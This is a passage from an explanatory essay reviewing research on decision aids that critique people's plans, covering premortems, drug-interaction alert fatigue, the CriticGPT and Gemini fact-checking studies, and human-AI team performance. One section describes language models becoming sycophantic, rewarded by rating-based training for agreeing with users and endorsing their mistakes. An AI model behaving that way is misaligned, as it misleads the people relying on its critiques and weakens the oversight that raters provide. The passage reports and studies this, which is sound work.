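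Another approach is to ask the what-if question and leave the person to answer it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft the AI had produced from it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. Another had to identify an assumption behind a step. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

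The what-if group accepted faulty work most often and the assumptions group least often. The difference between these two was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no exercise. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful.

The paper also contradicts itself on accuracy, ranking the assumptions group first in the raw figures but last in the adjusted analysis. The adjusted analysis reverses the order of the tasks too, with people apparently doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. The researchers may therefore have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until they clear this up, the result is weak support for either exercise.

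Even if the raw figures are correct, the two exercises differed in more than the type of question. A language model wrote possible assumptions for each step, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template, so the assumptions group received more information about the plan. A question about the most critical step is also unlikely to reveal that a step is missing. And because no computer worked out the consequences, people could imagine whatever outcome they liked. The experiment therefore has little bearing on an aid like the dispatcher's, which would have shown a 100-minute delay.

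### Imagining that the plan has failed

A what-if test examines only the assumptions that somebody thinks to change, and the premortem is a method for finding more of them. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts it with an ordinary critiquing session, where the team asks what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has already failed badly. Each team member writes down reasons for the failure, and they take turns reading them out. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

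A premortem can bring out facts that people have kept to themselves. In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's example of a military project to build software for air campaign planners. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said that the program wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. A computer critic with no information about the laptops could not have raised this problem.

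The best-known figure in favour of premortems is wrong, or at least badly worded. Klein says a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington showed that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". As Collins points out, people in the experiment gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they treated the event as certain, but the experiment did not measure how good those reasons were, so the extra ones may or may not include any that matter.

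Collins describes a later experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. Their confidence then recovered most once they had thought of solutions. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a larger drop in confidence among students who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, though only 53 people took part.

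Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A team told to assume that a plan failed can find reasons for the failure even when the plan is good, just as an appointed devil's advocate can. None of these students carried out the plan, so the experiments can't show whether their doubts were justified.

Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring the quality of the ideas. According to Collins, they gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem came up with more risks that an expert panel considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding risks that had unexpectedly caused problems in the real project on which the exercise was based. This is the most encouraging result for the method, although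 the teams had four to six people each, so there can have been only about 20 of them.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) describes four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced participants' confidence, but it also had the side effect of making them more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than participants who hadn't imagined failure to do anything to improve their results.

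Outside causes can be useful in a contingency plan, since the dispatcher can't control the storms but can prepare for them. But a team may list only such causes and overlook its own mistakes. The lack of action is a more serious problem, because imagining a failure does no good until someone turns it into a trigger with a response attached. Klein also expected a premortem to make teams more alert to early signs of trouble, which would help at a checkpoint, but he offered no measurements of this.

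A person can question an interpretation in the same way. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a course for naval officers, developed in the research programme that also produced the Navy's air-defence displays. An officer first builds a story that explains what an unidentified aircraft is doing. He looks for evidence that conflicts with the story, then for the assumptions he would need to explain the conflict away. Finally, he plans for the possibility that the story is wrong.

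In one exercise, the officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball shows his assessment is wrong, and he has to explain how that could be. If he has judged a silent aircraft hostile, he might answer that its radio was on another frequency. The crystal ball then rules out that explanation, and he has to find another. The course also teaches officers to question an assessment only if they have time, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't quite fit.

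Cohen and colleagues reported that trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence in simulated incidents and agreed more with an expert's assessments. The result is more relevant to operators than the experiments with students because the officers were professionals working on problems from their own field. But a program that prompted untrained officers with the same questions might not have the same effect as the training.

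### Treatment plans with branches

Wang and colleagues tested MedGPT Clinical Explorer, an AI aid built to produce contingency plans, with 250 physicians. It is for lung cancer patients for whom several treatments are reasonable and some important fact is still missing. For each patient, it proposes three distinct treatments and two variations, and lists the standard treatment separately for comparison. Each proposal includes the conditions the patient must meet, the risks, the signs to monitor and a fallback. The program also lists tests that could change the choice of treatment, with a next step for each possible result.

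In one case, a 68-year-old's cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. Radiotherapy might control the tumour, but the patient had scarred lungs and needed continuous oxygen, and the treatment could permanently damage the remaining lung function. The program ranked a conservative form of local radiotherapy first, with tests as checkpoints before it began. Doctors were to confirm that the cancer had returned, find out whether it had spread and assess how much treatment the lungs could tolerate. The results were the triggers for the next step. If they were favourable, doctors would go ahead with the radiotherapy. If they were unfavourable, doctors would switch to gentler palliative treatment or supportive care. If they were unclear, doctors would keep to the more cautious option and reassess.

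The program ranks its proposals, and physicians could read them before writing their own strategy, so it is a recommending aid that also provides contingency plans.

Twenty senior physicians, who had not seen the program's output, wrote 240 requirements for good strategies in 40 cases. Language models then scored the participants' strategies against these requirements. The program helped most with contingency plans, the part of the score that covers alternative treatments and the conditions for choosing or abandoning them. Physicians who used the program scored about 21 points higher on this part than those without help, and about 9 points higher than those with a reference tool.

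It is less clear that they wrote better ones. Two surgeons rated 120 strategies for overall acceptability, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the scores (0.67, where 1 would be perfect). But the score is meant to measure completeness, and when the researchers deleted relevant content from a set of strategies, it fell in only 20 of 36 comparisons and rose in 15.

The program also had trouble with the branches themselves. Wang and colleagues changed the conditions in 48 test scenarios to see whether its plans would adapt correctly. Thirteen of the results met every requirement, 23 needed a clinician's review, and 12 had at least one clear gap, most often in the prerequisites for a treatment, the order of steps or the fallback. A doctor can easily overlook a faulty fallback when the main plan looks sound, and will need it only after something has gone wrong.

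When the program wrote strategies in the same format as the physicians, it scored 19 points higher than the physicians who had used it. The physicians may have left out good advice, or just material that an experienced doctor wouldn't bother to write down. The study did not record what they read, accepted or rejected. All the cases had played some part in developing or evaluating the program, so it might do worse on new ones.

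Because the doctors never carried out the strategies, none had to decide at a checkpoint whether to switch. Direct tests of that step also appear to be lacking for other contingency-planning aids. A suitable experiment would give some operators an aid for building triggers and alternatives, and others a recommendation based on the same information. All would then carry out their plans in a simulator where the forecast is sometimes wrong. The researchers would need to count the failures avoided, the losses from unnecessary switches, and the time spent preparing unused alternatives.

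## How critiques themselves go wrong

Critics raise false warnings and miss faults. A false warning can make a flight crew lose 20 minutes by turning away from a gap in the storms that stays open. How much damage these errors do depends on how people respond. A doctor who has seen too many pointless objections may stop reading them, while one who trusts the critic may stop looking for faults herself or abandon a sound plan.

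### When most objections are wrong

Suppose a hospital's doctors write 1,000 prescriptions, and 50 are wrong. A critic flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones (45) and 10 per cent of the 950 correct ones (95). Only 45 of its 140 objections, about 32 per cent, are right.

The critic judges nine out of ten prescriptions correctly in each group, but there are 19 times as many sound prescriptions as wrong ones, so its mistakes about the sound ones swamp the rest. If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *H* is the share of those that the critic catches, and *F* is the share of sound proposals to which it objects, then

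share of objections that are right = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

| Proposals that are wrong (*p*) | Wrong ones caught (*H*) | Sound ones objected to (*F*) | Objections per 1,000 | Objections that are right | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 140 | 32% | 5 |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 145 | 34% | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 64 | 70% | 5 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 49 | 61% | 20 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 108 | 8% | 1 |

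Catching every mistake barely improves the share of objections that are right, but cutting false alarms to 2 per cent more than doubles it. Designers can usually cut false alarms by raising the threshold for objecting, though this also lets more mistakes through, as in the fourth row. In the last row, more careful doctors, who make one mistake in a hundred, use the original critic, and only about one objection in twelve is right. A critic that suits trainees may therefore annoy specialists.

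In the first row, a doctor who dismissed every objection unread would be right 68 per cent of the time and would save the minutes it takes to read them. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can come to override alerts automatically, including those that could prevent harm. A doctor who did this would get no benefit from the critic's 45 correct objections.

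### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software is a critic that has been in use long enough to show this on a large scale. It checks each new drug against the patient's other drugs and raises an alert if the pair is on a list of known interactions. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found an override rate of 90 per cent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, put the rate at about 80 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 per cent.

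A doctor can override a warning and still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent), and another 27 per cent said that they would adjust the dose as recommended. The software counts these as overrides because the doctor kept the drug. It would also count an override if the doctor in the drug case kept clarithromycin and ordered the extra blood test, even though the critique would have worked. But a busy doctor may also pick "will monitor" because it is the quickest way past the alert.

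Researchers have asked experts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that 84 per cent were appropriate in intensive care, where many alerts concern minor risks. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides in primary care and judged 68 per cent appropriate. Most of the others exposed patients to specific dangers, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may exaggerate the problem. But nearly a third of the sampled overrides were mistakes even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that the share of appropriate overrides for interaction alerts ranged from 0 to 95 per cent,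 probably because the studies differed in their alerts and standards as well as their doctors.

An alert can also be correct but useless. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals, covering the six months before and after each hospital introduced electronic records. They found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or about 1 in 186, harmed a patient. Some of the rest may have been harmless because staff were watching for problems. Even so, software that raised an alert for every potential interaction would almost always be warning of harm that doesn't occur.

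Two of the five hospitals switched on interaction alerts with their new records and three did not. The alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. They found that alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but again did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The odds of these interactions were 14 per cent lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44 per cent lower to 34 per cent higher, so a useful benefit remains possible.

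In *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari told Australian Pharmacist that her team had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked. She also thought that adding more alerts unfairly shifts responsibility onto clinicians. If the one alert that mattered appeared among a dozen that didn't, the hospital can still point out that the clinician received a warning. This is close to the double-bind that Woods described in 1985, with a critic in place of the machine expert.

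### Quieter alerts

The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested this in nine Dutch intensive care units by limiting alerts to drug pairs considered high-risk in that setting. The units switched to the new system one after another, in random order, and the researchers compared patients treated before and after the switch. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations given fell by 12 per cent after adjustment (confidence interval 5 to 18).

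This is good evidence that a well-chosen set of alerts changes what patients receive. It is weaker evidence that showing fewer alerts caused the change, because only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The trial removed unimportant alerts in those five units, but it apparently introduced alerts in the other four, and that alone might have reduced risky prescribing.

Cutting the number of alerts doesn't reliably make doctors heed the ones that remain. In the 2024 pooled analysis, override rates were high even after hospitals had made large cuts. Doctors may keep overriding alerts out of a habit they formed over years of seeing more of them, though hospitals may also have cut the wrong ones.

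Another approach is to keep the minor alerts but make them less insistent. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54 per cent, and the 52,146 reminders stopped 1 per cent. The reminders included alerts about drugs prescribed for a condition they aren't meant to treat, which the hospital classed as low-risk. Some of those prescriptions were probably reasonable exceptions, but a prescription for the wrong disease would also have gone through.

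The high figure for mandatory alerts doesn't show that the alerts were right, because an alert that stops a sound prescription also counts as a success. A hospital that makes an alert mandatory has decided that its rule is more reliable than the doctor's judgment, which may well be true for a few dangerous drug combinations.

Who receives an alert may matter as much as how it looks. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a review of alternative designs, found that prescribers accepted interruptive pop-ups least often. The alternatives included grading alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for each override. Only one alternative, giving pharmacists and prescribers different alerts to suit their jobs, appeared to increase acceptance. A pharmacist can check a dose without interrupting a conversation with a patient,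 then ring the doctor about the alerts that matter.

### Silence taken as approval

The critic in the first example passes 860 prescriptions, of which only five (about 0.6 per cent) are wrong. A doctor who stops rereading those prescriptions is being fairly sensible, but the same habit is dangerous with a weaker critic.

Suppose doctors would find 40 per cent of their own mistakes by rereading their prescriptions, which would reduce the 50 wrong prescriptions to 30. If they rely on the critic instead and act on all its correct objections, only five remain. But if the critic catches only 30 per cent of mistakes, 35 remain, more than if the hospital had not used it. A critic that replaces a person's own check therefore has to catch more mistakes than that check did. A critic with a few dozen rules can be useful alongside a doctor's own check but a poor replacement for it.

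Doctors can also misjudge what the critic has checked. An interaction checker that finds nothing wrong with clarithromycin hasn't checked whether the patient has heart failure instead of an infection. The doctor may know this if she stops to think, but a green signal like the one in the Kenyan clinics looks like approval of the whole plan. She can then make the same kind of omission error that Skitka's students made when their aid gave no alert.

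Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, used simulated drone flights to separate two ways of depending on an aid. Compliance is acting when the aid raises an alert, and reliance, in their narrower sense of the word, is carrying on with other work when it doesn't. They started from earlier data suggesting that false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance. If so, people who have learned to dismiss a critic's objections because many are false alarms may still assume all is well when it raises none, and so lose the benefit of both the critic and their own checking.

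People who notice that a critic misses faults should go back to checking for themselves, which is slower but safer. But in many jobs they don't notice. A radiologist may not learn for years that a scan she and the program both passed showed a cancer. The lower cancer count among scans tagged as normal at the German screening sites may reflect this problem.

A critic could display what it has and hasn't checked instead of a green light, for example "no interaction among the five drugs on record; diagnosis not assessed". Doctors who read this would no longer think the critic had approved the whole prescription, but few would still be reading it after a hundred prescriptions. A hospital could also plant known faults that the critic misses and count how many its doctors find. This would at least show whether the doctors were still looking for faults themselves.

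### Giving up a sound judgment

Incorrect objections can persuade people. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up about 35 per cent of their correct answers when the program was wrong, and corrected about 64 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right.

At those rates, doctors using the critic that raises 140 objections would correct about 29 of the 45 mistakes it caught (45 × 0.64) and give up about 33 of the 95 sound prescriptions it questioned (95 × 0.35). The critic would do slightly more harm than good if every abandoned prescription became a wrong one. If it objected to only 2 per cent of sound prescriptions, doctors would give up about seven and still correct 29. These totals are only an illustration, because the rates come from doctors who saw a rival answer with citations rather than a critique. A doctor who gives up a sound prescription also often does little harm, because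 she replaces it with another sound one, as when she changes clarithromycin to doxycycline.

In the German screening programme, radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net alerts, of which 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. In the other 873 cases, about 43 per cent of all the alerts that led to no diagnosis, the radiologist gave up a verdict that seems to have been right. Colleagues stopped 536 of these cases at the consensus conference, so only 337 women came back for tests they turned out not to need. Many people would accept that in exchange for finding 204 cancers, even though the second reader would have caught some of them anyway.

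Most critics are not based on a consensus conference. In the American trial where GPT-4 commented on doctors' reasoning, nearly one in five changes in the scores for diagnosis and next steps were declines. A hospital might ask for a second opinion whenever a critique leads a doctor to change a treatment plan, but only if this happens rarely enough for colleagues to take each request seriously. It could also require the critique to include a fact the doctor can look up, such as the warfarin in the patient's record. That helps when the fact settles the question, but the citations in the dermatology study often didn't.

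### Critics with the same blind spots

A critique is less useful when the critic and the decision-maker learned from the same sources. Suppose the 1,000 prescriptions now come from a program, and 20 of its 50 mistakes come from a gap in the medical texts that both it and the critic learned from. The critic misses all 20 and catches 27 of the other 30 (90 per cent). It now misses 23 mistakes instead of five, and a prescription it passes is more than four times as likely to be wrong as before (2.6 per cent against 0.6).

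The hospital might not find this out by testing. If pharmacists plant errors in some prescriptions, those errors are unlikely to fall in the gap that the two programs share, and the critic may still catch 90 per cent. A fair test needs mistakes that the first program made, and someone has to find them without using the critic.

Language models can also be sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that when raters can't judge an answer well, this training may reward answers that only look good. People like being agreed with, so a model can learn to agree. A critic that echoes the doctor's answers, as the model in the American trial partly did, endorses her mistakes instead of objecting to them.

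It is better to have the model answer before it receives the doctor's plan, or to remove any sign of which plan she prefers, than to tell it to object every time. Objections made every time would be as uninformative as those of an appointed devil's advocate. To make up for gaps in the training texts, the critic needs a different source of information. A critic that can run code or look up the patient's latest blood test may find a fault that rereading would not reveal.

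### When a machine wrote the draft

So far, a person has usually made the proposal that the aid critiques. If a program drafts the prescription and the doctor only reviews it, she is again using an aid that recommends, even if a second program criticises the draft. She then has two machine opinions and may not form her own. In the drug case, the borrowed amoxicillin affected the decision because the doctor thought about it while choosing a drug, and she may never make that choice herself if she starts from a draft.

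OpenAI paid contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and used the ratings to train the model, but the contractors missed many of the faults in the code it wrote. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out these faults. To get practice material with known faults, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

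In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT was asked to write a program that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files from "/safedir2". CriticGPT's critique identified this security hole, but it also criticized less important features of the same code and overstated their seriousness.

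CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's natural mistakes, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's in 63 per cent of comparisons, and preferred those by a human working with CriticGPT to those by a human alone in 60 per cent. These margins are modest, and the comparisons didn't test whether the critiques led to better code.

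The critic also reported far more imaginary bugs and made far more trivial complaints than people working alone did, and people working with it fell in between. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of its critiques, and longer ones caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. This is the same tradeoff as in setting the acceptance threshold, and they did not know which length would serve the raters best.

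When the contractors received a critique to start from, they often deleted comments but less often added any. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. They may have added little because the critic had already found what they would have found, or because they looked less hard once it had finished; the study's results are consistent with either explanation.

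In another test, the researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and found a serious fault in 24 per cent of cases. Second raters who had no critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 per cent of the answers first rated flawless. The critic clearly helped people find worse answers, but some of the 24 per cent may have been sound answers that reviewers marked down because of the critique. In the other three-quarters of the cases where the critic reported a problem, reviewers found no serious fault.

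The least encouraging result came from programming-contest problems. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to say which of two machine-written solutions worked and which failed. An early version of the critic made no significant difference. This was perhaps the fairest test for shared errors, because the failures were a model's own and nobody had picked them for being easy to see. In the main experiments, people had either inserted the bugs or already caught them. But the researchers blamed a lack of computing power, since they had generated many solutions for each problem and only one critique of each.

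These models are several generations old, so the share of bugs they caught is weak evidence about current ones. How people used the critiques may have changed less. Jain and colleagues studied this use more directly in 2025, when they had people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for an average person working alone.

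The researchers then concentrated on 280 sentences where the assistant had little confidence in its verdict. It was right about only 60.5 per cent of these, and a majority vote of unaided people did better, at 71.3 per cent. So people and the assistant did not simply fail on the same sentences. On this set, the researchers compared nine forms of help, with about 70 people using each:

- People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict did very well when the verdict was right, with 86 per cent correct against 71 per cent for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help.
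- People who saw only the search results and quotations improved from 71 to 79 per cent when the hidden verdict was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64 per cent against 62, so the evidence at least did no harm.
- People who saw two opposing cases, one for each verdict, did about as well as people without help, whether the assistant was right or wrong.

Only the quotations raised accuracy significantly over the whole set, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. With nine forms of help to compare, one might do that well by chance. Still, the pattern resembles that of the hypothesis-driven aids, where hiding the program's answer reduced over-reliance. It is also a reason for caution about critics of machine-written work, because most of them produce a reasoned verdict on somebody else's text.

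When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult set, and the full assistant, with its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than they were without help.

Practice also makes the paper's best result harder to interpret. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when the assistant decided the sentences it was confident about and people aided by quotations decided the rest. The same division of work with unaided people had produced 89.3 per cent, but those people had less experience when they rated the sentences. In the final round, unaided people brought the figure to 90.3 per cent. The number of votes per sentence differed between rounds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gain over the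 assistant alone seems to have come from giving people the sentences it was unsure about rather than from showing them quotations.

A reviewer can recover some independence by making a small proposal of her own before she opens the draft. The doctor could write down the drug she expects to see, and a programmer could list the cases the code has to handle. Either could then check both the draft and the critique against what they wrote. Judging by the forcing steps in the meal experiment, this would probably prevent some mistakes and leave many. It also takes time, and people ask a machine for a draft mostly to save time.

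## When a recommendation is better than a critique

Letting a machine answer first can save time and improve accuracy. A critiquing program leaves the decision with a person, who may be worse at it than the machine. If a program picks the right antibiotic more often than a doctor does, her patient could reasonably ask why it only comments on her choices. It could instead recommend a drug or prescribe one itself. These options need separate arguments, because a doctor still has to approve a recommendation.

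### When the machine is more accurate

On a yes-or-no question, an operator's overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which is harder when the machine is more accurate.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. They would have done better to accept all its answers, so more than half of their overrides must have been wrong. In another task, people identified birds in photographs with an AI that was also right 73 per cent of the time. They scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

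A meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its differences are given in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the AI was the stronger of the two, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When the person was stronger, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.46.

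In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The losses are therefore evidence against having a weaker person check a stronger machine. They don't show that a recommendation is better than a critique, since the person makes the final decision in both cases. For a hospital that won't let a program prescribe, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and there the AI helped most (0.74) when it was stronger than the person.

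The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs. The researchers identified the better performer after seeing the scores, so luck will sometimes have raised its score, whereas an employer has to choose between person and machine in advance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair scored 0.35 below the better of the two working alone (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. Still, the result agrees with the earlier review, which drew on almost entirely different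 experiments.

Recent studies of doctors fit the pattern too. In the 2026 dermatology study, physicians scored 82.6 per cent with a program's help. Judging by the published counts, the program alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the physicians would have gained about 5 points by accepting all its answers. But it seems to have missed only two of just 16 questions, so a different set might have closed the gap. The lung cancer program also outscored the physicians who had used it, though on a measure meant to reward completeness.

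In both studies, the program received a prepared question or case, so somebody had already decided which facts mattered and written them down. In the drug case, nobody had entered the borrowed amoxicillin. We can learn little from a program's score on prepared cases about how often such omissions happen in a clinic.

### Routine cases

Critiquing every decision also wastes effort when most decisions are easy. In the antibody study that compared a critic with an automated version, the critic had a clear advantage only where the computer's knowledge was deficient.

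This suggests dividing the cases. Suppose a clinic has 900 routine prescriptions and 100 unusual ones. A program working alone gets 2 per cent of the routine ones and 30 per cent of the unusual ones wrong. A doctor with a critic gets 5 per cent and 15 per cent wrong, respectively.

| Who decides | Routine mistakes | Unusual mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program decides everything | 18 | 30 | 48 |
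| Doctor with critic decides everything | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Program takes routine cases, doctor with critic takes unusual ones | 18 | 15 | 33 |

Dividing the work gives the fewest mistakes and leaves the doctor 100 prescriptions to think about instead of 1,000. But the program has to recognise which cases are unusual. If it mistakes half of the 100 for routine, the number of mistakes rises to about 40, which is still better than either alternative. Yet the cases it fails to recognise are probably also the ones it handles worst. If it got all 50 of those wrong, the total would be about 75, which is worse than either alternative.

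The experimental evidence for dividing the work is weaker than the arithmetic behind it. In the 2024 review, only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would do. The average gain over the better of the two alone was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that pairs who split the work did better than other pairs, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

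### What happens when the automation fails

An average over ordinary cases can also hide what happens when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a generalisation about degrees of automation ("DOA"), which they sum up with a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, the group had found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but that people with more automation coped worse when it failed. They also tended to understand less of what was going on.

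The harm appeared greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which is where a recommending aid begins. This gives only limited support for stopping short of recommendations, because just two of the six experiments that crossed this line measured how people coped after a breakdown. A breakdown in these tests also meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the work by hand, which is a different problem from an aid that keeps running and gives wrong advice.

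*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports an experiment on whether people accept wrong diagnoses from decision aids and have trouble returning to manual work after using them. In the experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some worked without help. Others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended what to do, or one that carried out its recommendation once they agreed. All three aids improved performance. Students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the aid that acted, but they tended to accept wrong diagnoses from all three, so withholding a recommended action wasn't enough to protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

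Researchers dispute whether any of this holds for experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated fault was in the plant's valves, while the aid kept working. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the trade-off applies to real workplaces remains an open question.

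### Patriot and Aegis

Some decisions leave no time for a critique. A crew with an incoming missile on its radar can't draft a response, read comments on it and revise. The crew's realistic choices are to let the machine act, have a person approve the machine's recommendation, or rely on a drill.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems with similar abilities, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify a target and fire at it without human input, although a person can halt the engagement. The crew can also do the identification or the firing themselves. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, since a ballistic missile leaves the crew very little time to respond. The Navy preferred human decisions, gave several qualified sailors the job of identifying each aircraft, and warned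 them in training that the identification equipment might malfunction.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and a person had confirmed the engagement. Critics of the Army's training said it emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, so crews had learned to react fast and trust it. The argument from speed also holds only if the machine has classified the target correctly, because a crew has only seconds to stop a ballistic missile but no need to fire at a friendly aircraft.

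Aegis was also the system aboard the USS *Vincennes* when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. If the crew had accepted that identification, nearly 300 people would have lived. A very simple critic might also have saved them by comparing the crew's report with the radar and displaying "altitude rising". Such a message takes a second to read and doesn't require the critic to produce an alternative plan, but the crew was already fighting Iranian ships and might have missed it.

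Two disasters can't show which policy is safer. The ships and batteries faced different threats 15 years apart, and a fair comparison would also need to count the attacks each policy stopped. But the disasters do suggest choosing the mode by the type of threat, with automatic firing for ballistic missiles and more human judgment for aircraft, if the system can reliably tell the two apart.

Emergencies also make wrong advice more dangerous. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 experiment in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and 75 per cent of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

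### Should the machine's word replace your reasons?

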